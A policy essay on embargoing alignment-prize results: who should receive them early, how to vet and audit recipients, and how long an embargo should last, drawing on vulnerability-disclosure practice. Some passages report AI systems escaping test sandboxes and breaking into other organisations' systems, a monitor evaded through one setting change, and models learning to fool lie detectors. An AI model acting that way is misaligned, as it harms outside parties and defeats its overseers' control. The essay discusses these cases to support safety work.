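An embargo is a poor way to prevent false confidence in a method. It gives the method to frontier developers, whose mistakes would matter most, and keeps it from most of the people who might correct them. The panel would do better to publish the method with a plain statement of what it doesn't cover and pay another team to attack it. Such checks seem to be rare. In a small pilot study where one person did all the coding, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. If that sample is roughly representative,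 a large prize could be the only outside endorsement a method has, and developers may take it as certification that the method is safe.

### Three invented winners

Suppose three entries win in the same year. One is a proof that agents trained in a certain way won't resist being switched off. It includes no training code or saved data. The panel can't name anyone who would misuse the proof or any company whose work it would speed up, so it leaves the first part of the template blank. The panel publishes the proof in full so that mathematicians can look for mistakes. The main risk is false confidence, because real neural networks may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The panel therefore lists those assumptions at the top of the announcement.

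The next winner is an interpretability tool, a set of detectors that read a language model's internal activity and flag answers the model appears to know are false. It doesn't reduce training costs, but a developer could train a model until the detectors stop flagging its answers, and the model might learn to evade them instead of being honest. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related problem with Grover, an AI system that writes fake news. When its designers filtered Grover's articles through a detector, the ones that got past it were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

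The panel publishes the paper, the code and half the detectors, which is enough for outsiders to test the tool on open models. It gives the other half only to a safety institute, because frontier developers could train against them. The panel will reconsider after a year, or sooner if the institute finds a model that passes the public detectors and fails the private ones.

The last winner is the robustness method, whose safety benefit the panel cannot cleanly separate from its data saving. The panel could remove the settings that produce the saving, but a well-funded competitor that knew such settings existed could search for them. The panel therefore asks one developer, under contract, to test the method on a larger model. If the saving disappears at that scale, the panel publishes, since there is little reason to wait. If the saving holds, the panel embargoes the method for six months,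 logs the decision and commits to a second review on 1 September. This is the least certain of the three decisions. The panel is betting that the recipients will spend the time on safety and that nobody else will find the method first.

### The two ways to be wrong

If the panel publishes a result it should have restricted, trailing developers get a capability gain that outweighs the safety benefit. If it restricts a result it should have published, outsiders can't find its faults or build on it, and developers outside the recipient group train less safe models. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a published result, whereas a panel can release a withheld one later. This favours restricting a result when the panel is unsure, although the months of research lost to the delay can't be recovered either.

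Setting a date to reconsider can justify holding back a result at a much lower risk of serious spillover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a result with serious spillover does 60 points of harm, and permanently restricting a result without it does 40. If *p* is the probability that the spillover is serious, permanent restriction is better than publication when 60*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. Now suppose the panel can hold the result for six months and will know by the end whether the spillover is serious. If it isn't, the delay has done only 6 points of harm. Holding is then better than immediate publication when *p* is above about 9%.

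The lower threshold is justified only if the panel learns something during those six months. It could learn from a test on a larger model whether the data saving is real. It is much less likely to learn what an entire industry will eventually do with a new idea, and in 2017 it would have learned almost nothing in six months about how RLHF would be used. If the panel can't say what evidence it is waiting for, the hold only postpones the decision.

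The panel's members may also be more afraid of releasing a harmful result than of holding back a useful one. If a published method speeds up a race, everyone can see who approved it, but few people will notice a safety improvement that never happened because a method stayed secret. Naming the members in the log could add to this bias because it makes them easier to blame for a bad release. The date for reconsidering works against this bias because the members then have to justify keeping the result secret a second time.

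## Choosing and vetting the recipients

A panel that embargoes the robustness method for six months still has to decide who gets it during that time. Early access could be worth a great deal to a company that trains large models, so the panel should expect lobbying from applicants and complaints from those it turns down.

### Four possible gatekeepers

The simplest option is for the prize funder to choose the recipients. It already has a contract with the winner, and it can withhold the method from each recipient until they sign one too. But a funder rich enough to offer a billion dollars may well own shares in an AI company, and it would then be deciding whether that company gets an advantage over its rivals. A private funder also doesn't have to explain its choices to anyone.

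An independent panel separates funding from the decision about who receives the research, but it is hard to staff. Outside evaluation of AI companies has the same problem. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that so few people have the expertise that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical. They prefer that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on their findings. A panel could adopt both rules, though it would still need the funder's contract to enforce its decisions.

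An industry body would know better than most outsiders what a developer could do with a new training method. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six would probably apply, so the Forum would be choosing between its own members and their competitors.

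Unlike the other three, governments can forbid access by law. On 12 June 2026, a US directive suspended access to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*, the Commerce Department later let Anthropic restore access for a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies the group would include. Applicants will find it hard to argue that they belong on a list they can't see.

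A safety institute usually has less power than the government it belongs to. Meserole describes the channels between developers and the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. A developer might therefore tell an institute less about how it plans to use the method than it would tell a private panel.

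| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Conflicts of interest | Legal powers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize funder | Varies; can hire advisers | May own shares in applicants | Contract | Weak outside its own board |
| Independent panel | Good if it can find members | Members' past or future employers | Only through the funder's contract | Good if it publishes reasons |
| Industry body | Strong on training and deployment | Applicants are members | Agreement among members | Mainly to its members |
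| Government institute | Strong on testing and security | National interest | Mostly voluntary, with state powers behind it | To ministers and legislators, but often in secret |

Splitting the job among several bodies is probably best. An independent panel would choose recipients by published criteria, and the funder would bind the recipients by contract. A safety institute would check their security, and an industry body could advise on technical questions without voting. This is slower than letting one body decide, so the organiser should set it up before anyone wins the prize.

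### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Forum already runs a private channel among companies that an organiser would be likely to consider. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
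- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- "Capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

All three categories cover problems, and none clearly covers a method for solving one. The Frontier Model Forum may apply them loosely. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members had shared, along with security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It doesn't explain what these protocols were. They could have been training methods or procedures for handling dangerous requests. The update also reports that the exchange supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gives no figures or examples.

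For a prize, the agreement's limits on use are more relevant than its categories. Members may use what they learn only for listed purposes, which include safety research, testing and better safeguards. One permitted use is improving defences against attacks such as adversarial inputs, "for safety and security purposes only". The robustness method would fit that description, but it also saves data. A contract for the method would therefore have to specify what the recipient may do with that saving, because a general promise to use the method for safety wouldn't make this clear.

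Before the agreement, the Forum tried out briefings on its members' publications, which is the closest it has come to early notice. The briefings again dealt with flaws and threats, namely jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies.

Every Chinese developer is outside the channel, as are Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to explore sharing with governments, but in May 2026 it still described both as future work. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can tell each other under competition and export-control law, so members' lawyers may slow this down.

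### The Linux distributions' list

Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives detailed admission rules for a much older private channel, used to report security flaws in Linux. Linux is a free operating system that many organisations package and maintain in their own versions, called distributions. Someone who finds a flaw affecting several distributions can email a private list, and its members prepare fixes before the public learns about it. In May 2025, Openwall named 21 members, including Debian, Red Hat, and teams at Amazon and Microsoft.

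An applicant must meet nine criteria. It must actively maintain its distribution, serve users outside its own organisation and do more than repackage someone else's version. It must take part in public security discussions, handle encrypted email, accept the list's policy and contribute work. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in the public discussions with no tie to the applicant, must vouch for it. It must also have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall reasons that a few days' notice won't do much for users if their distribution is slow to release fixes.

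Members of the list may use a report only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They may share it only with people on their own team who need to know. If a member leaks something, it must inform the list and the person who reported the flaw as soon as it finds out, then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak. Members also divide up the list's work. In the 2025 version of these rules, Red Hat was responsible for proposing fixes and Amazon for watching public channels for signs that a flaw had leaked or that someone else had found it.

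A prize panel could copy most of this, but it would lose one of the list's main advantages, which is that members have many chances to show whether they deserve their place. Openwall counts 139 embargoed reports in 2026, while a prize may produce one embargoed result in several years. Recipients would also be more tempted to break the rules. A distribution that knows about a flaw early gains little commercially whether it keeps to the rules or breaks them, but the robustness method could save its recipient a lot of money.

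### Vetted access to Mythos and Astra

AI companies themselves restrict who can use models that can break into computers. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the number was about 200 in June, that the new recipients were based in 15 countries, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Anthropic now takes applications. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it offers that model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, with a separate verification programme for each group.

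OpenAI has tried to verify a much larger number of people. Its programme, now called Daybreak, is open to individuals as well as organisations. For each request, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An earlier version, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, required organisations to describe their defensive work and use the model only internally, so they couldn't build it into products for their customers.

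In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Red adds more advanced defence and some offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the change came days after OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would use Daybreak to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards.

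These schemes and the Linux list share models or flaws rather than research methods, which makes mistakes in choosing recipients easier to correct. An AI company runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch what a customer does and close the account, and in June the US government had all access to Mythos 5 suspended. A panel can't withdraw a method once a developer's engineers have read it, so it has to vet recipients more carefully than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

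### What to check about an applicant

Security is the first criterion, and recent events have made it harder to assess. A developer has to protect the method from its own AI agents as well as from hackers and disloyal employees. Charnock and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The panel should therefore find out where an applicant would store the method and which people and agents could read it.

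The applicant also has to be able to use the method before the embargo ends. If the embargo runs from 1 March to 1 September and a developer won't begin its next large training run until October, it doesn't need the details in March and could get the paper in September with everyone else. The panel could ask applicants for the dates of their planned runs, although companies guard these closely and a safety institute may have to check them in confidence. An institute that applies to receive the method itself needs a different test, such as whether it has the staff and computing power to look for faults in the method.

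The panel can judge an applicant's record by comparing its past safety promises with what it did. It could check whether the company published the test results it had promised and whether it let outside evaluators publish unfavourable findings. A new company will have little record to judge, and a rule like the Linux list's one-year requirement would exclude it even if its intentions were good. The panel could give such an applicant a less sensitive result first.

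Jurisdiction affects whether the contract can protect the method. The panel needs to know which court could enforce the contract, whether a government could force the recipient to hand over the method, and whether export law allows the organiser to send it.

The last check is whether the applicant can keep its safety staff separate from the people who make its models more capable. This is feasible for some results, such as the detectors for false answers, which could go to a small team that tests finished models and never shows the detectors to the people who train them. It is close to impossible for the robustness method, because the people who run the main training would also apply the method. For a result like that, the panel could ask for a list of everyone who will see the result, but it shouldn't count on separation to prevent spillover.

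### Two schemes that never started

In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), the forum author porby outlined an earlier proposal for a hub that would share sensitive alignment research among researchers instead of companies. In one of porby's hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the robustness method, an independent researcher finds a trick that makes models generalise better and score well on tests of helpful and honest behaviour. The trick also makes training so fast that a small model built on a workstation predicts text better than a much larger OpenAI model. The researcher thinks somebody in alignment should know, but has no trusted contacts and fears telling the wrong person.

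In another case, a researcher wants to know whether anyone is already working on a topic, but asking publicly would draw attention to obscure findings that capabilities researchers could use. The last case involves an employee of a large company that happened to find something relevant to alignment. The company won't pursue it because it doesn't improve capabilities, and won't publish it because it might reveal future products.

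Under porby's plan, anyone could submit a question, paper or code to the hub, but reading would require explicit approval. Each item would have its own access level, and only a handful of people could read the most sensitive ones. Contracts would require readers to keep the material secret. Some readers would also have to monitor submissions, advise the contributors and connect researchers with one another, since most contributors couldn't browse the hub themselves.

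porby didn't think the hub needed extreme security. It would hold alignment research that overlapped somewhat with capabilities, and a company that wanted such knowledge could more easily hire a senior researcher from a rival than steal files. Competition was a greater concern. Members might have to hide some items from employees of rival companies, and an employer might regard anyone who had read the hub's contents as legally tainted and keep them away from capabilities work. A place to submit capability-related work might also encourage people to do more of it, though porby expected secrecy to limit the harm.

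porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. The general reaction was that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had. No one was enthusiastic about coordinating it. porby concluded that it would need highly trusted, well-informed people who were paid to manage the hub instead of doing research, and doubted that this was a good use of them. porby also expected that people in large organisations wouldn't submit anything they wouldn't publish openly.

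Another commenter thought porby had asked the wrong question, because the hub was meant to solve a field-wide problem that individuals might not notice in their own work. That commenter suggested a single shared workspace with no access levels, which would need far less management. porby agreed that another design would probably do better.

A dozen informal replies are weak evidence. Unlike the hub, a large prize could pay its coordinators and would give people a strong reason to submit their best work. But it can't increase the number of people who are trusted and expert enough to handle the results, and the time they spend on vetting would still come out of research.

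A government-backed scheme also failed to start. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US government began trying to design a separate system for giving those details to vetted scientists with a legitimate need.

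In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, public-health officials and the journals in Geneva. According to its report, participants saw that a system for sharing the redacted details with selected recipients would be hard to create and regulate quickly because of the national and international issues involved. They decided that redaction wasn't viable because public-health workers needed the findings urgently, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US biosecurity advisory board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

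The board recommended controlled access to the H5N1 details after the papers had been written, when no system existed to provide it. A prize organiser can avoid that problem by choosing who will control access and signing the contracts before the contest closes. It also has fewer people to vet, since only a few companies train frontier models, whereas flu researchers and health officials all over the world had a claim to the H5N1 details. Export law could still be an obstacle. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and other governments could treat a powerful training method similarly.

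### Checking that recipients keep the terms

If the five developers accept the conditions suggested earlier, someone has to check that they use the robustness method in their next model, report the results to the safety institute and don't use the data saving to train a larger model.

Charnock and colleagues describe embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in a developer's offices, with the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee who assesses risk would have. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did the first in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting would relabel an agent's activity so that the monitor largely missed it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating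 the attack on Hugging Face.

An assessor could check the first condition by reading the training code and testing versions of the model saved during training. They could check the second by comparing the developer's report with its internal test records and interviewing the people who ran the tests. The third is much harder to check because the assessor would need to know what the developer had planned before it received the method. The panel should therefore have each recipient deposit its training plans with the safety institute before 1 March. Even then, a company could deposit an inflated plan, or change its plan for reasons unrelated to the method.

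No one has tried this kind of check either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could eventually verify limits on the computing power a developer uses in training, but the assessments they recommend for now cover agent monitoring, agent security and model alignment. A broader review of training practices would involve working closely with the whole capabilities team, which goes beyond their recommendations.

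Assessors also need to be free to report what they find. At OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved in the attack, and OpenAI had the right to redact almost any non-public information from their report. Some possible agreements would let a developer block publication of the findings. Terms like these could defeat the purpose of a prize contract. Each recipient should have to let the assessor report a breach to the release panel, even if the public version leaves out the details.

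The assessors would learn valuable secrets too. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an assessor can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners joining a bank they have supervised. They also favour continuous assessment over occasional visits, because a developer's systems change quickly. Continuous assessment of five developers would require five teams for at least six months, and few organisations are qualified to provide them. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded assessors, so the panel may be able to add its conditions to assessments already under way.

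Detecting a breach doesn't undo it. The panel could sue the company or exclude it from future results. It could also publish the method early, which would end the offender's exclusive access, but recipients who had kept their promises would lose theirs too.

### Chinese, European and open-weight developers

A Chinese company that trains models close to the frontier meets this proposal's definition of a frontier developer. If developers are told first because their models could do the most damage, the same reason applies to Chinese developers. Excluding Chinese developers would also leave them behind their American rivals, and there is some experimental evidence that falling behind encourages unsafe choices.

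Including Chinese companies would pose serious practical obstacles. An American or European funder would have difficulty enforcing a contract in China, and a government could require a company to share what it had received. Many of the people involved would also see Chinese companies as the competitors the embargo is meant to slow. Meserole warned Congress about foreign rivals that copy American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and noted that DeepSeek has faced this accusation. An organiser in the United States should take legal advice before inviting Chinese applications, since export controls may override the panel's judgement.

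If the panel excludes some frontier developers, several highly capable models will go without the safety benefit until the embargo ends. The panel should weigh this delay when deciding whether to embargo the result at all.

European developers raise fewer legal problems, and Anthropic's expansion of Mythos access to organisations in 15 countries shows that vetting across borders is possible. The main question about a company like Mistral is whether it will train a large enough model during the embargo to make early access worthwhile. Such a company also has reason to worry about relying on an American gatekeeper, because when the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 in June, the permission covered US organisations.

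Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, so anyone can download and change the models. Some of these developers are Chinese, but Meta, a Forum member and an early example of the approach, has also released open-weight models for years. Researchers can study the weights for clues about how a developer trained a model, though the weights don't reveal this directly, and users can remove safeguards that the developer added. The Linux list forbids members from shipping even an undocumented fix during an embargo, because a fix can reveal the flaw. A rule that strict would defeat the purpose of the robustness method, which does no good until developers use it in real models. The panel could instead let open-weight developers train with the method but ask them not to release the weights until the embargo ends. A developer that can't accept the delay would have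 to wait for the paper.

### Refusals and appeals

The Linux list discusses applications in public, so rejected applicants get an explanation and others can judge whether the decision was fair. In 2013 someone applied on behalf of Enea Linux. Solar Designer (2013), of Openwall, replied that he couldn't quickly find any information on Enea's website about security updates or how it responded to flaws, and that the list couldn't consider an applicant without it. The same person applied again in 2015, and the discussion turned to the list itself. One participant suggested telling members only that a serious flaw existed and making them contact the finder for details. Henderson (2015) asked whether anyone would need private lists under that policy.

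A prize panel could hold the same kind of discussion if it approves recipients before there is a winning result, because there would be no result to leak. Companies would still want to keep their security arrangements and training plans private, so the panel could publish its decision on each criterion and keep the supporting evidence confidential.

Timing is the main reason to hear appeals early. If the method goes out on 1 March and a developer wins its appeal two months later, it has missed a third of the six-month head start its rivals received. The panel could delay delivery to everyone until it has heard all the appeals, but that would also delay the safety work. Approving recipients in advance avoids both problems, except for companies that become frontier developers after the list closes. For them the panel could keep a fast procedure with a two-week limit.

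The people who hear an appeal shouldn't be the ones who made the decision. Navaie's rule for disputed secrecy, that at least half of the second committee must be new, would work here too. The appeal committee should be able to overturn a refusal if the panel misread the evidence or applied a criterion to one applicant and not another. It shouldn't admit a company just because exclusion hurts its business, since that will be true of nearly every company the panel turns down.

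## Setting the length of an embargo

The six-month embargo in the robustness example, from 1 March to 1 September, is just a round number. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some of its papers back for as long. Software makers usually get much less time to fix a flaw, and the organisations that set those deadlines are now shortening them because flaws don't stay secret for as long as they used to.

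### What an extra month buys and costs

The value of an extra month of embargo depends on what the recipients can do in it. A developer might need a few weeks to reproduce the robustness method on small models, and then have to wait for a training run large enough to matter. If that run starts in May, an embargo ending in April covers only the small-model tests, while extending it to June also covers the large run. Extending it again to September adds much less, unless another recipient's run starts in July.

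The harms of an embargo build up more steadily. During each additional month, outsiders can't look for faults in the method, and excluded developers train models without it. Someone could also discover the method independently or leak it, and a leak is more likely when there are more recipients.

This suggests choosing the shortest embargo that covers the training runs recipients have already planned. The panel should list those runs before it sends anything out, because developers reapply an alignment method to each new model, so a recipient that wants more time can always point to another run.

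### Deadlines in software security

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline and has changed the details several times. In 2020 it tried publishing the details of each flaw 90 days after reporting it to the software maker, whether or not a fix existed. Willis (2021) announced a replacement, the *90+30 policy*, which gave users time to install fixes. If the maker patched a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77, and one patched on day 83 was published on day 113.

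Project Zero went back to a flat 90-day deadline on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that language models have made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. Attackers can also use a model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private for another 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The deadline will fall to 60 days and then to 30.

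Three days later Anthropic announced cuts to its own deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives much the same reason. A 90-day window made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but Anthropic no longer believes it can.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* limits embargoes to 45 days, whether or not a patch is available. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or if the fix requires changing an established standard. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) leaves the timeline open by default, partly because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to resolve.

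| Who sets the deadline | Time from private report to publication |
|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
| Linux distributions' list | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 |
| OpenAI | No default limit |

Fourteen days can be enough for the Linux list because Openwall asks people to consider contacting the faulty software's maintainers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributions hear about the flaw and they only have to package and deliver it. A prize panel could also base the length of an embargo on how much work recipients have to do. A safety institute might need two weeks to check that a detector works on a finished model, while a developer that has to train a new model needs months.

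Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because software makers warned that an immediate cut would expose flaws they couldn't yet fix in time. They might also rush to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones reported by other people, or decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Some critics think even the gradual version is too harsh. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects overworked maintainers to burn out and give up. A two-week embargo on a training method could fail similarly, since a recipient that can't train a model in that time has no reason to start the safety work early.

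### Whether deadlines speed up the work

A software maker has a reason to delay a patch, because it pays for a rushed fix while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model this problem with two players. A planner acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a flaw private. The maker then decides when to release its patch, knowing that an unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous once it is public.

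Arora, Telang and Xu find that the maker typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The planner therefore shortens the private period to speed up the patch, which sometimes comes out on the day of disclosure. Their model also lets the maker choose the patch's quality, and they find that more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the planner can shorten the period further. But the shorter period can raise the total harm, because it leaves users who can't protect themselves more exposed.

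There is some evidence that publishing a flaw puts pressure on software makers to fix it. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosing a flaw made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the effect of publication itself rather than of a deadline still weeks away, but a maker that expects the pressure has a reason to patch before publication.

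Project Zero's record is closer to a test of whether deadlines speed up fixes. Its researchers had previously let software makers set the timetable for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero (2019), updated in July 2025, counts 1,927 flaws since it began offering a 14-day grace period in February 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within the 90-day deadline and another 238 during the grace period. Only 60 became public without a fix. The cluster of fixes just after day 90 suggests many makers were working to the deadline. One maker also responded 40% faster over seven years. But Project Zero had no comparison group, and software makers may have been getting faster for other reasons.

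A deadline doesn't help if a software maker lacks the staff to meet it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Some of the rest had probably been reported too recently to be fixed, but the known patch rate is still far lower than Project Zero's.

The bigger problem is that frontier developers wouldn't fear publication for the same reason software makers do. A software maker that misses the deadline leaves its customers exposed to attack. If a frontier developer has done nothing with the robustness method by 1 September, it loses only its exclusive access, which was going to end anyway. The deadline gives the developer a reason to use the method quickly, and the quickest use may be to train a more capable model. The software evidence therefore gives good reason to set an end date, but little reason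 to expect that the date will lead to safety work.

A panel could add some of the missing pressure by publishing, on the day the embargo ends, which recipients used the method and what their safety tests found. Project Zero does something similar when it labels a flaw "Deadline-Exceeded" because the software's maker didn't fix it in time.

### How quickly a secret decays

Recipients get the full embargo period only if nobody outside the group learns the method before it ends. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributions on a five-day embargo for a flaw called Dirty Frag. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

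As a simple model of how this risk affects longer embargoes, suppose leaks and independent rediscovery together end secrecy at a constant rate of *r* per month. The chance that a result is still secret after *T* months is then exp(−*rT*). Integrating that chance over a *T*-month embargo gives an expected period of exclusive use of (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r* months.

If *r* is 0.1, there is a little under a 10% chance of losing the secret in any given month. A six-month embargo then has a 55% chance of lasting to the end and gives the recipients an expected 4.5 months of exclusive use. A twelve-month embargo has a 30% chance and gives 7.0 months. Nobody has measured *r* for alignment results, so 0.1 is purely illustrative, as are the other rates in this table:

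| Rate *r* per month | 3-month embargo | 6-month embargo | 12-month embargo | No end date |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 2.8 months | 5.2 months | 9.0 months | 20 months |
| 0.1 | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.0 months | 10 months |
| 0.3 | 2.0 months | 2.8 months | 3.2 months | 3.3 months |

At a rate of 0.1, doubling the embargo from six months to twelve adds only 2.5 months of expected exclusivity. The extension helps only if the secret is still safe after the first six months, and the chance of that is 55%. If it is safe, the recipients can expect 4.5 more months of exclusivity rather than six, because the secret could still get out during the extension. Multiplying 4.5 months by 55% gives 2.5 months.

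If secrecy ends because someone posts the method online, outsiders can read it too, so the embargo stops harming them at the same moment that it stops benefiting the recipients. In that case, a high *r* mostly means that the panel's choice of length matters less, and the longer embargo isn't necessarily a mistake.

The case for a shorter embargo is stronger when a rival finds the method and tells nobody, because the recipients have lost their head start over that rival while independent researchers are still waiting to see it. This seems quite likely to happen. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. According to The Decoder, he wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet.

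If secrecy always ends quietly, each further month of embargo is certain to do some harm but has only an exp(−*rT*) chance of doing any good. The panel should end the embargo when that chance falls to the ratio of the monthly harm to the monthly benefit. At *r* = 0.1, the best length is about eleven months if a month of delay does a third as much harm as a month of exclusive use does good, and four months if it does two-thirds as much. At *r* = 0.3, these lengths fall to under four months and about six weeks. Secrecy could in practice end quietly or openly, so the best length would be somewhat longer than these figures.

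### Embargoes and the pace of AI

Researchers often track AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time of one such measure at 4.2 months. If the length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 during a six-month embargo and 8 in a year. At that rate, a developer whose best model handles eight-hour tasks on 1 March would have one that handles 23-hour tasks on 1 September.

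Task length doesn't measure how hard a model is to align, but a method that worked on the March model might not work on the September one, and independent researchers would only then be starting to test it. Many people formed their sense of how long six months is when progress was slower. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR originally estimated that task length was doubling about every seven months. At today's faster rate, progress that used to take six months takes less than three and a half.

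The length of the embargo also has to be compared with how many months the excluded developers are behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Both figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks, and an open model that scores well on benchmarks may still be less useful in practice. The gap may also have changed since.

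Suppose an excluded developer is seven months behind and needs two months to test the robustness method before a large training run. By October it will have a model as capable as the recipients' models were in March. To train that model with the method, it needs the paper by August, or earlier if the run takes a month or more. If it is three months behind, it needs the paper by April. A six-month embargo is too long in both cases. The developer would train its model without the method, even though that model would be as capable as the ones that justified telling frontier developers first.

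Supporters of an embargo could reply that the excluded developer will take longer to catch up without the data saving. That is true if a shortage of data is holding it back. If it is short of chips instead, the embargo hardly slows it down and mainly makes its next model less safe.

#### Automated research and rediscovery

AI has almost certainly made it easier to rediscover software flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023. Part of that increase could come from people sending more reports of every kind, but Anthropic also sees a higher rate of rediscovery as models improve.

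As AI systems do more alignment research, it might follow the same pattern, though probably not for every kind of result. People looking for software flaws often point similar models at the same code, and a working exploit shows that they have succeeded. Anyone searching for the robustness method could also check their progress easily, because an AI system could try thousands of variations on small models and count the errors and the training examples used. A method for preventing hidden goals is much harder to check, so the judges' verdict on it may be harder to rediscover than the method itself.

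The decay model assumes that *r* stays constant, which is too optimistic if rediscovery is getting easier. In a deliberately severe example, *r* starts at 0.1 and doubles every four months, like task length. The chance that the secret survives six months is then 35%, compared with 55% if *r* stays constant, and the chance that it survives a year is 2% instead of 30%. No evidence shows that rediscovery speeds up this fast, but a slower speedup would be enough to make a one-year embargo unrealistic.

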